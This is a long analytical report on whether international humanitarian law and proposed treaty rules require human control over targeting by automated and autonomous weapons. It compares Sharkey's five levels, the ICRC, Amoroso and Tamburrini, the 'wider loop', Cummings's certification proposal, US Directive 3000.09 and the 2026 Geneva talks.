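This reasoning is a better legal objection to many Level 4 systems than the presumption of civilian status. In the earlier example, a reviewer checks 40 of 100 proposed targets and the system attacks the other 60, six of them wrongly. If the targets are parked vehicles and two more reviewers are free, the commander has not done everything feasible, because he could easily have had the other 60 checked. He probably has done everything feasible if the targets are missiles due to land in a minute. An army that employs too few reviewers can't always use the shortage as an excuse. Kimberley Trapp, whom Sari cites, argues that states must develop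 the means to gather the information they need, in proportion to their resources.

If a reviewer is no better than the program at spotting errors, Article 57 gives no reason to wait for her. Sari accepts that an army may delegate all four parts of verification to a machine if the machine verifies targets reliably enough and the military benefit outweighs any likely harm to civilians. Moyes would still object, so the two sides disagree about whether a person's judgment has legal value apart from its accuracy.

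### The Red Cross position on judging in advance

The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate this to a machine, though machines may perform technical tasks. In a 2026 paper that Sari quotes, it concludes that because an autonomous weapon selects its targets after activation, the person who activates it must make the legal judgments beforehand, for every possible strike in the area and period of use. Nobody could do this for a city over a week. The ICRC therefore wants limits on the types of target and on where, when and for how long armies use these weapons. It doesn't regard every Level 5 weapon as unlawful, but it recommends banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand and predict, and those that target people directly.

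The ICRC has made similar demands of software at Levels 2 and 3. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, it wrote that the design and use of decision-support systems must enable combatants to make the judgments the law requires. A Level 3 screen that showed a target and an "approve" button but no evidence would not meet that requirement.

Sari considers the ICRC's position on autonomous weapons inconsistent. Article 57 requires verification of "the objectives to be attacked", which he takes to mean particular people or objects. If a commander launches a weapon to find any rocket launcher in a district, she has no particular launcher to verify yet. If only people may make the legal judgment, nobody can complete it, and every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Some lawyers accept that conclusion, but the ICRC doesn't. Sari would instead drop the claim that people can never delegate a legal judgment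 to a machine.

Sari is right that at Level 5 a person or a program has to finish the verification after the commander gives the order. A defender of the ICRC could reply that a commander can sometimes check everything her order covers. For example, if a drone watches a valley all night and finds three vehicles, all rocket launchers, an order to destroy any launcher in the valley covers three verified targets. But people knew of those particular targets at launch, so by the test used earlier for search areas, this attack is at Level 1.

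Proportionality is even harder to settle in advance. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest programming a limit on civilian harm for each kind of target, and think that one civilian per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in an intense war. But they point out that military advantage depends on context, so destroying a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. A target's value can also change within a single mission. A weapon that applied the tank limit to 20 tanks in turn could kill 20 civilians, even though the last tank may be worth much less than the first once the other 19 are gone.

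Sari thinks nobody can assess proportionality until there is a particular target, and he sees three ways to handle this after launch. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person who decides, make the assessment itself, or break off the attack whenever civilians might be harmed. He doubts that current AI can make the assessment. Breaking off is technically the easiest, but it rules out many attacks that a commander could lawfully order. If the weapon refers the decision to a person, the attack is at Level 3 when the weapon waits for an answer and at Level 4 when it doesn't.

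The proportionality rule can't excuse mistaken targets. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* discusses an anti-tank weapon that might also attack civilian construction vehicles. It argues that using the weapon could still be lawful if destroying the tanks were vital, no more discriminating weapon were available and the risk to civilians did not outweigh the advantage. But a construction vehicle that the weapon selects and destroys is its target, not incidental damage, and Sari notes that the proportionality rule applies only to attacks directed at military objectives. If a commander expects one in ten of the vehicles that match the weapon's target description to be construction vehicles, she has some doubt about every match and must first ask whether she can feasibly reduce that doubt.

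### Whether Level 4 reverses the presumption of civilian status

Sharkey rejects Level 4 partly on legal grounds. He argues that letting an attack go ahead unless a person intervenes undermines the presumptions that protect civilians. Articles 50(1) and 52(3) require attackers to spare a target if they doubt that it is military, but at Level 4 a target is attacked even if nobody has looked at it.

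The argument treats an operator's silence as doubt. But she may be silent because she is busy, or because she has checked the target and is satisfied. The presumptions govern what an attacker must do when the information leaves doubt, and Sari points out that they do not specify who or what must apply the standard. A program that holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level already gives doubtful targets the benefit of the doubt. If that level is high enough and the program's confidence is accurate, the targets that reach the operator are not in doubt in the legal sense, and her veto is an additional check.

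Sharkey's argument holds if the army relies on the operator to resolve the doubt. Suppose commanders set a program to select anything it rates as 60% likely to be a rocket launcher, expecting an officer to rule out the lorries. If she runs out of time, the system attacks vehicles that the commanders thought still needed checking, which reverses the presumption. An assessor can test for this by asking the commanders whether they would use the same threshold if nobody were checking the targets. If they would not, the system should not attack when the officer fails to respond.

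The argument also depends on the target. The presumption in Article 50(1) covers people, and the one in Article 52(3) covers objects that normally have a civilian use. An incoming missile is neither, so an automatic defence that fires at one does not reverse either presumption. An airliner is a civilian object with civilians on board, so the presumptions matter if the system might confuse the two. The law can be stricter for people. The Israeli Supreme Court held in 2006 that an army needs "information which has been most thoroughly verified" before it attacks a civilian on the ground that he is taking part in hostilities. A program's general success rate does not provide such information about a particular man.

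A commander might answer Sharkey by verifying the area beforehand. If she establishes that a valley contains no civilians and nothing civilian that the system could mistake for a target, no doubt remains when the operator stays silent. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that an army may use a weapon that can't reliably tell civilians from combatants in a place without civilians, if the army can confine it there. They add that the weapon arguably needs a time limit as well, because few places are always empty.

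The time limit is essential because verifying an area shows only who was there at the time. If civilians enter the valley at random, on average once every 12 hours, the chance that nobody has entered is 92% an hour after the check and 37% after 12 hours. Sari reports that the Danish and Norwegian manuals apply the same principle to target lists. Under both manuals, putting a person or object on an approved list does not complete verification, and attackers must keep reassessing the target until the attack.

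International case law also discourages judging targets by area. In 2009 an appeals chamber rejected an attempt by Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place, and required a case-by-case assessment of who the victims were. The ruling counts strongly against calling an inhabited district a military zone and attacking whatever moves in it. It counts less against a commander who has cleared a valley and keeps watching it, because she has evidence about everyone who could be there.

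So the presumption argument fails if the commander's check was good enough to remove the doubt and remains valid until the strike. The operator's veto can help to keep the check valid. If she sees a shepherd walk into the valley, she can stop the attack, as Article 57(2)(b) requires. With a lawful Level 4 system, most of the verification would therefore happen before anyone switches it on, and the operator would use the veto to respond to what has changed since.

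### What existing law settles and what needs a new rule

Existing law forbids some conduct at every level. At Level 1, an officer who shells a building based on a three-day-old photograph breaches Article 57 if a drone was free to take a new one, even if she thought about the decision for a long time. At Level 3, an officer breaches it by approving a target without opening a file she had time to read. If her commander set a quota that left her no time to read it, he may share the blame. At Level 4, a commander may not let attacks go ahead unreviewed if a review is feasible and would catch errors without any real military disadvantage. At Level 5, nobody may send a weapon to hunt fighters in an inhabited town if the weapon can't reliably tell them from civilians.

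The law does not forbid any of the levels as such. Lawyers who think that only a human being can make the required judgments would disagree about Level 5, but neither the wording of the Protocol nor the practice of states clearly supports them. Prohibiting Levels 3, 4 and 5 outright, as Sharkey would, would therefore require a new rule, as would setting a fixed minimum time for each target or banning autonomous weapons that target people. Sharkey's five conditions also go beyond existing law, although several describe what Article 57 will often require when there is time.

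States have been negotiating a possible text in Geneva ahead of a UN conference in November 2026. The June 2026 draft mentions "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could mean that a person must make every legal assessment, or only that a person must be accountable for it. The first reading would come close to banning Level 5, while the second would add little to existing law.

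The draft's definition also excludes a weapon if the people carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Some delegations worry that an army could avoid the rules by having a person rubber-stamp whatever the program proposes. A weapon designed for Level 3 and used at Level 5 might escape a new treaty this way, but Article 57 would still bind the officer who approved the targets and the commander who gave her 20 seconds for each.

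## Choosing the level of control to require

Existing law does not outright forbid any of the five levels, so a government or treaty conference that wants to require a minimum level has to choose it. Roboticists, lawyers and defence ministries have proposed very different ways of choosing, partly because they want human control for different reasons.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give three reasons to require human control. First, a person can act as a fail-safe, stopping a faulty weapon before it hits civilians. Second, a person can answer in court for an unlawful attack. If a weapon chooses its own target, the commander, the manufacturer, the programmers and the officials who approved the weapon can each claim to have played only a small part, and a court may be unable to convict anyone. Third, human dignity requires a moral agent to make decisions about life and death in war, even when those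 who may die are enemy soldiers.

These reasons can lead to different answers. Suppose tests showed that a program picks the wrong target half as often as trained officers do. Someone who wants human control only to prevent mistakes should then let the program decide, but someone who thinks a machine's decision to kill a soldier wrongs him would still object, however accurate the program became.

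### One rule for every weapon

Sharkey applies the same verdicts to all weapons. He considers Level 1 the ideal. Level 2 could be acceptable if the operator demonstrably deliberates about whether each candidate is a permissible target and whether attacking it is necessary. He rejects Level 3 because of automation bias. He rejects Level 4 because a short time to veto leaves the operator no time for doubt, and because an attack that goes ahead by default undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. He rejects Level 5 because its weapons select targets and apply violent force autonomously.

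That reason for rejecting Level 5 repeats the level's definition, so it will persuade only people who already object to autonomy. His earlier work gives better reasons. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) summarises his view that autonomous weapons would interact unpredictably in a chaotic battle, could push the pace of war beyond human control and would make wars easier to start.

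The main attraction of a single rule is that governments would find it hard to evade, because none could claim that its own weapon was a special case. An inspector would need to know who found the target and whether the operator had other targets to choose from, but not where the weapon was, what its mission was or how its software learned.

Some weapons are special cases. A ship's crew cannot deliberate about each incoming missile, and a ban on guns like Phalanx would endanger the crew without protecting many civilians. In 2014 Sharkey's own committee, ICRAC, put such defences in a separate category, "Sense and React to Military Objects". The five verdicts leave out this exemption, and anyone who adds it has to define which weapons qualify.

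The single rule is also doubtful at Level 3, because the experiments suggest that the risk grows only gradually between Levels 2 and 3.

### A default with exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose Level 1 or 2 as the default for every weapon and every use. They allow less human control only as an exception that states have agreed internationally for a specific type of weapon and a specific use. They write each exception as an "if-then" rule that sets the level based on the mission, the place and the way the weapon operates.

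The rules depend on whether the targeting is deliberate or dynamic. In deliberate targeting, an armed force attacks military objectives that it already knows about and has mapped. In dynamic targeting, it attacks targets that turn up unexpectedly or that it could not locate beforehand.

| If | Then | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed exception applies | Level 1 or 2 | States have not agreed that less control would be enough |
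| People know that the military objectives exist and have mapped them with reasonable certainty | Level 3 | People chose the targets during planning, and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed |
| The weapon pursues targets as they appear, in a place such as the high seas or a desert, and a person confirms that no civilians or civilian objects are there | Level 3 | Somebody still has to check for enemies who are wounded or surrendering |
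| The weapon only defends occupied sites or vehicles, for example against incoming shells and rockets | Level 4 | People may be unable to react in time |
| The weapon loiters, learns how to make decisions or works in a swarm | Strong pressure towards Level 1 or 2 | Its behaviour is harder to predict |
| Nobody takes part after activation | Not allowed (Level 5) | Limits set in advance are not enough by themselves |

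The ban on Level 5 has one narrow qualification. Limits on area and time can be enough if they are so strict that every targeting decision is traceable to a person. For example, a salvo of missiles may divide up a line of tanks that an operator has already identified. Amoroso and Tamburrini put this attack at Level 1 because the operator chose all the tanks.

They do not extend this to the Brimstone, a British missile that can search a "kill box" drawn by its operator and hit targets it finds there. Because the missile cannot loiter, the operator has to believe there are targets in the box, but does not choose any of them. An earlier Brimstone worked only in this way, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modified version that let a person select the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini take this as evidence that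 even the armed forces that own such weapons have doubts about them.

Unlike the 2019 report, the 2020 article limits the Level 4 exception to systems that defend against objects, not people. It also extends the exception to devices that shoot down rockets fired at a tank, except where many civilians are nearby.

One practical reason given for Level 3 is that the radio link to a distant weapon may carry too little data for Level 1 or 2. But this reason undermines the exception that Amoroso and Tamburrini make for Level 3. They allow it because an operator can check whether the scene has changed, and a link too weak to show her the scene properly is also too weak for that check. A government that adopts this exception should require a recent picture of the target with every request for approval.

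The rules on levels are one part of the treaty that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose. States would also have to train operators to recognise the limits of the software, and to design weapons that give an understandable reason for each target they propose. Each state would have to tell the others which weapons it uses under an exception, and might have to keep records of each engagement for an international body to inspect. Without such records, nobody outside the armed force could tell whether it had followed the rules.

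### Rockets, a radar and a truck

The rules are easiest to judge by applying them to particular attacks.

Level 4 is enough for a weapon that defends a base against rockets, because it only defends and the rockets arrive within seconds. A crew supervises the weapon and can shut it down. If the system also calculates where the rockets came from and fires back, it is attacking a place where people may live, so the default applies again and a person must choose the target.

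The exception also relies on the software to recognise a rocket. The Patriot's software got this wrong before both of the 2003 shootings. The batteries were defending occupied sites, so an exception for "defending occupied sites" would have allowed the Patriot's automatic mode. A safer wording would name the types of target that the software has recognised reliably in trials and exclude airspace that friendly or civilian aircraft are using.

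When staff have photographed an enemy radar on a hill and checked what it is, attacking it is deliberate targeting. Level 3 is then enough, with an operator confirming just before the strike that nothing relevant has changed. If the weapon can hit only that radar, people have chosen the target and the attack is at Level 1. The exception for deliberate targeting matters more when staff have mapped twelve radars and the program picks which to hit and when.

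Although the exception permits a lower level of control, it requires someone to look at the hill again before the strike, which the one-line definition of Level 1 does not. A government that adopts the default should therefore require a final check at Level 1 too, at least for weapons that take a long time to arrive.

Two of the rules conflict for a Harpy, which circles until a radar transmits. The mapped target allows Level 3, but loitering favours Level 1 or 2. Amoroso and Tamburrini call loitering a "compelling factor" but don't say whether it always takes priority. It probably should, because the staff's information gets older as the weapon waits.

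Suppose a drone's software detects a truck, possibly a rocket launcher, turning into a busy street in a town. No exception applies, because the target was not planned and civilians surround it. A person must therefore find the truck herself or choose it from several candidates. If the software presents only the truck for approval, the attack is at Level 3 and the rules forbid it, even if the officer watches the truck for an hour.

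An army could technically meet a Level 2 requirement by having the software add a bus and a bread van to the list, but this wouldn't improve anyone's judgment. Showing the officer the whole street without any marks would help her more. If she can't tell whether the truck is a launcher before it drives away, it may fire on her own side that evening. The rules allow for that outcome, and Sharkey accepts it.

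A default with exceptions is more practical than Sharkey's rule because governments that own Phalanx or Iron Dome could accept it without scrapping them. Its weakness is that it depends on international agreement. States would have to negotiate exceptions for particular types and models, and a manufacturer could change an exempted weapon's behaviour with a software update a month later. If states fail to agree on the default itself, a single government could still adopt the rules as national policy, but they would not bind its enemies.

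### Control at the planning stage

The Dutch government has supported a different approach, which Amoroso and Tamburrini call the "wider loop". As they describe it, commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. They might set the type of target, the area and the time period, and leave the weapon to find and attack targets within those limits. The 2020 article calls this kind of policy "boxed autonomy" and places it at Level 5.

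There is a good case for exercising human control during planning, when commanders usually have more time, information and legal advice than an operator has during the attack. If staff have studied a command post for a week, their judgment is probably worth more than a quick approval from somebody who has just come on shift. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree that control at the planning stage can suit targets that people have identified and mapped in advance.

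The approach works badly for targets that nobody has identified, because a planner who approves a type of target can't judge the surroundings of each one. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a state owes civilians a duty of care throughout the attack, but can't fulfil it under this approach once the weapon is on its way. They also quote the Red Cross, which told states in 2019 that the "wider loop" does not adequately capture the human control that the law requires.

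The seriousness of this objection depends on the size of the box. In the valley that civilians enter on average once every 12 hours, a commander would have to limit the search to about 37 minutes to keep the chance of a civilian arriving below 5%. In a town, where people come and go constantly, no useful period would be short enough. An assessor who hears that commanders exercise control through planning should therefore ask how long the weapon will search and how the planners estimated what might change in that time.

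### Certifying the machine

Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot whose research Sharkey cites against Level 3, doubts that the goal should be to set a fixed role for the human. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she calls meaningful human control ill-defined and "possibly a red herring", and argues for "meaningful human certification" instead.

She begins with two attacks that people controlled. In 1994, American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but a different controller on the same aircraft was talking to the fighters. One government investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing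 three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates.

Cummings concludes that people under stress, short of time and flooded with information often judge targets poorly, so having them present at the last moment may not amount to meaningful control. She would divide the task between two layers. At the strategic layer, people certify which targets are legitimate and under what conditions. At the design layer, the makers and buyers of the weapon prove through rigorous testing that it identifies and attacks such targets better than people would in similar circumstances, and that it is secure against hacking. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' legal immunity from liability for battlefield accidents.

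Cummings's argument is strongest for fixed, well-mapped targets. She says the Tomahawk hits them more accurately than a pilot can, and calls it an existing autonomous offensive weapon. Most such attacks are at Level 1 on Sharkey's scale, so the two disagree here mostly about the word "autonomous".

For moving and unexpected targets, Cummings wanted people to identify the target, because image-recognition software made gross errors when shown familiar vehicles in unusual positions. She thought that if a weapon ever proved better than people at this, armed forces would be obliged to use it. Her assessment of the software dates from 2019, so it is a poor guide to what current programs can recognise.

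Testing is the more lasting difficulty. Cummings acknowledges that engineers do not know how to test such systems for possible errors, and that nobody has worked out how to certify them, for weapons or for driverless cars.

Testing whether an automatic weapon makes fewer mistakes is especially hard when mistakes are rare. In 2003 Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft about once in every 20,000 sorties. To show with 95% confidence that an automatic battery would do so less often, testers would have to send about 60,000 simulated friendly aircraft past it without an error. A computer could run that many trials, but the result would hold only if the simulation resembled the next war, including the faulty transponders and radar interference that confused the Patriots. An enemy would also start looking for ways to fool the weapon as soon as it was in service.

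The comparison with people also depends on which crew is used. The Patriot crews of 2003 had poor training and little information, so a machine could outperform them and still perform badly. A fair test would compare the weapon with a well-trained crew that has a good display and enough time, since the armed force could provide those conditions instead.

Neither testing the weapon nor requiring Level 1 control would have saved the embassy, because people chose the target and the bomb went where they sent it. The review of the coordinates failed. Cummings says accountability for such mistakes is at least clear, but that helps investigators after an attack more than it protects the people attacked.

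A government can also require both certification and a particular level of control. It could require Level 3 and still insist that the program pass demanding tests, because the approver will probably miss some of the program's errors. The two requirements conflict only when somebody proposes removing the person from the decision if the program's test results are good enough.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

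American policy lets the required level vary with the circumstances. Directive 3000.09, which the US Defense Department issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires designers to make sure that people keep "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not use Sharkey's scale or assign a numbered level to any weapon.

The 2012 edition does describe some weapons that fit the scale. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that it allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided the weapons did not select people as targets. Their own Level 4 exception is almost the same. They also quote with approval the American delegates who told other states in 2018 that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context.

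The best argument for the policy is that nobody can foresee every weapon and situation. A rule strict enough for a crowded street would keep a ship from defending itself against missiles in time. People can also exercise judgment at many points, such as when they write the rules of engagement, test the software or decide not to deploy the weapon.

But "appropriate" has no definition that an outsider could apply. A commander who thinks carefully before sending out a Level 5 weapon has exercised judgment over the use of force, so the wording does not exclude Level 5. The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. This is a real check, but those officials work for the department that wants the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that the level should vary, but they want states to agree on the variations, while under the American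 policy the United States decides for itself.

A department that follows this policy could still make its decisions easier to assess by publishing, for each weapon, the lowest level of human control at which crews may use it, the types of target and places that level applies to, and the reason for choosing it. If the department won't share this information with its legislature even in confidence, calling a level "appropriate" means only that the department approved it.

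### Where the answers diverge

The next table applies each answer to the three attacks.

| | Rockets fired at a base | Known radar on a hill | Truck in a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey | Unacceptable at Level 4, unless ICRAC's separate category covers the system | Level 1, or Level 2 with proof of deliberation | Level 1, or Level 2 with proof of deliberation |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Level 4 | Level 3, or Level 1 or 2 if the weapon loiters | Level 1 or 2 |
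| "Wider loop" | Level 5, if commanders set the limits beforehand | Level 5, if commanders set the limits beforehand | Level 5, if commanders set the limits beforehand |
| Cummings | No approval of each shot | People certify the site and the weapon does the rest | A person identifies the truck, unless a weapon proves better at it |
| US policy | Supervision is enough | No fixed level | No fixed level |

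The truck is the hardest case. Sharkey, Amoroso and Tamburrini, and Cummings would all currently want a person to identify it. Cummings would change her answer if a weapon passed the right test, but the others would not, or not for that reason alone. When two people disagree about a weapon like this, it helps to ask each what test result would change their mind. If one says no result would, they disagree about the purpose of human control, and more data about the weapon won't settle it.

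### What states have agreed

States have not chosen among these answers. By 2019 they had adopted eleven non-binding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. A group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons then worked from 2024 to 2026 on the elements of a possible agreement.

The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and reports that Washington had sought flexibility in the parts about human judgment. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply.

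Neither account mentions a required level on any scale. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is close to the American wording and also leaves the level open. The adopted report therefore probably does not set a required level. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, for anyone who needs its exact wording for a legal argument.

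Some governments read even the general language narrowly. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye said that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It added that one paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person has already authorised, including for self-protection. The statement appears in an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record. On this reading, the report is compatible with something close to the "wider loop".

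The group's definition of an autonomous weapon is more precise. The chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers mainly intended. A weapon that can select and attack targets by itself therefore seems to meet it even if its crew normally approves each shot.

The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" takes a weapon outside the definition only if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined the group themselves, for example a particular formation. Specifying a class of targets from which the system picks is not enough. A missile salvo against an identified line of tanks would fall outside the definition, but a Harpy sent to destroy any radar along a coast would fall within it. This matches the test of whether somebody knew of the particular target at launch. The ICRC (2026) had urged states in August not to weaken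 the definition, but one campaign group told Reuters that states appeared to have done so.

Human Rights Watch reports that the final negotiations also removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blames Russia and the United States, among others. The cuts matter more to approaches that rely on these properties. Amoroso and Tamburrini's treaty would require weapons that can explain their proposals, and Cummings's certification depends on proving a weapon's reliability before anyone uses it.

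By then, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including a majority (70) of the convention's parties. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked the convention's November review conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a weaker result. States gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. According to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The newspaper, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries wanted a binding agreement but that the United States and Russia opposed one.

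The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC, however, regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

The mandate allows any of these answers. The conference president said the talks would clarify which weapons can be prohibited and which can only be regulated, and that work could produce a list of permitted exceptions. But the group has reached its results by consensus, so any government can block a fixed minimum. A state that wants a minimum level before 2028 will have to write it into its own military rules and procurement contracts.
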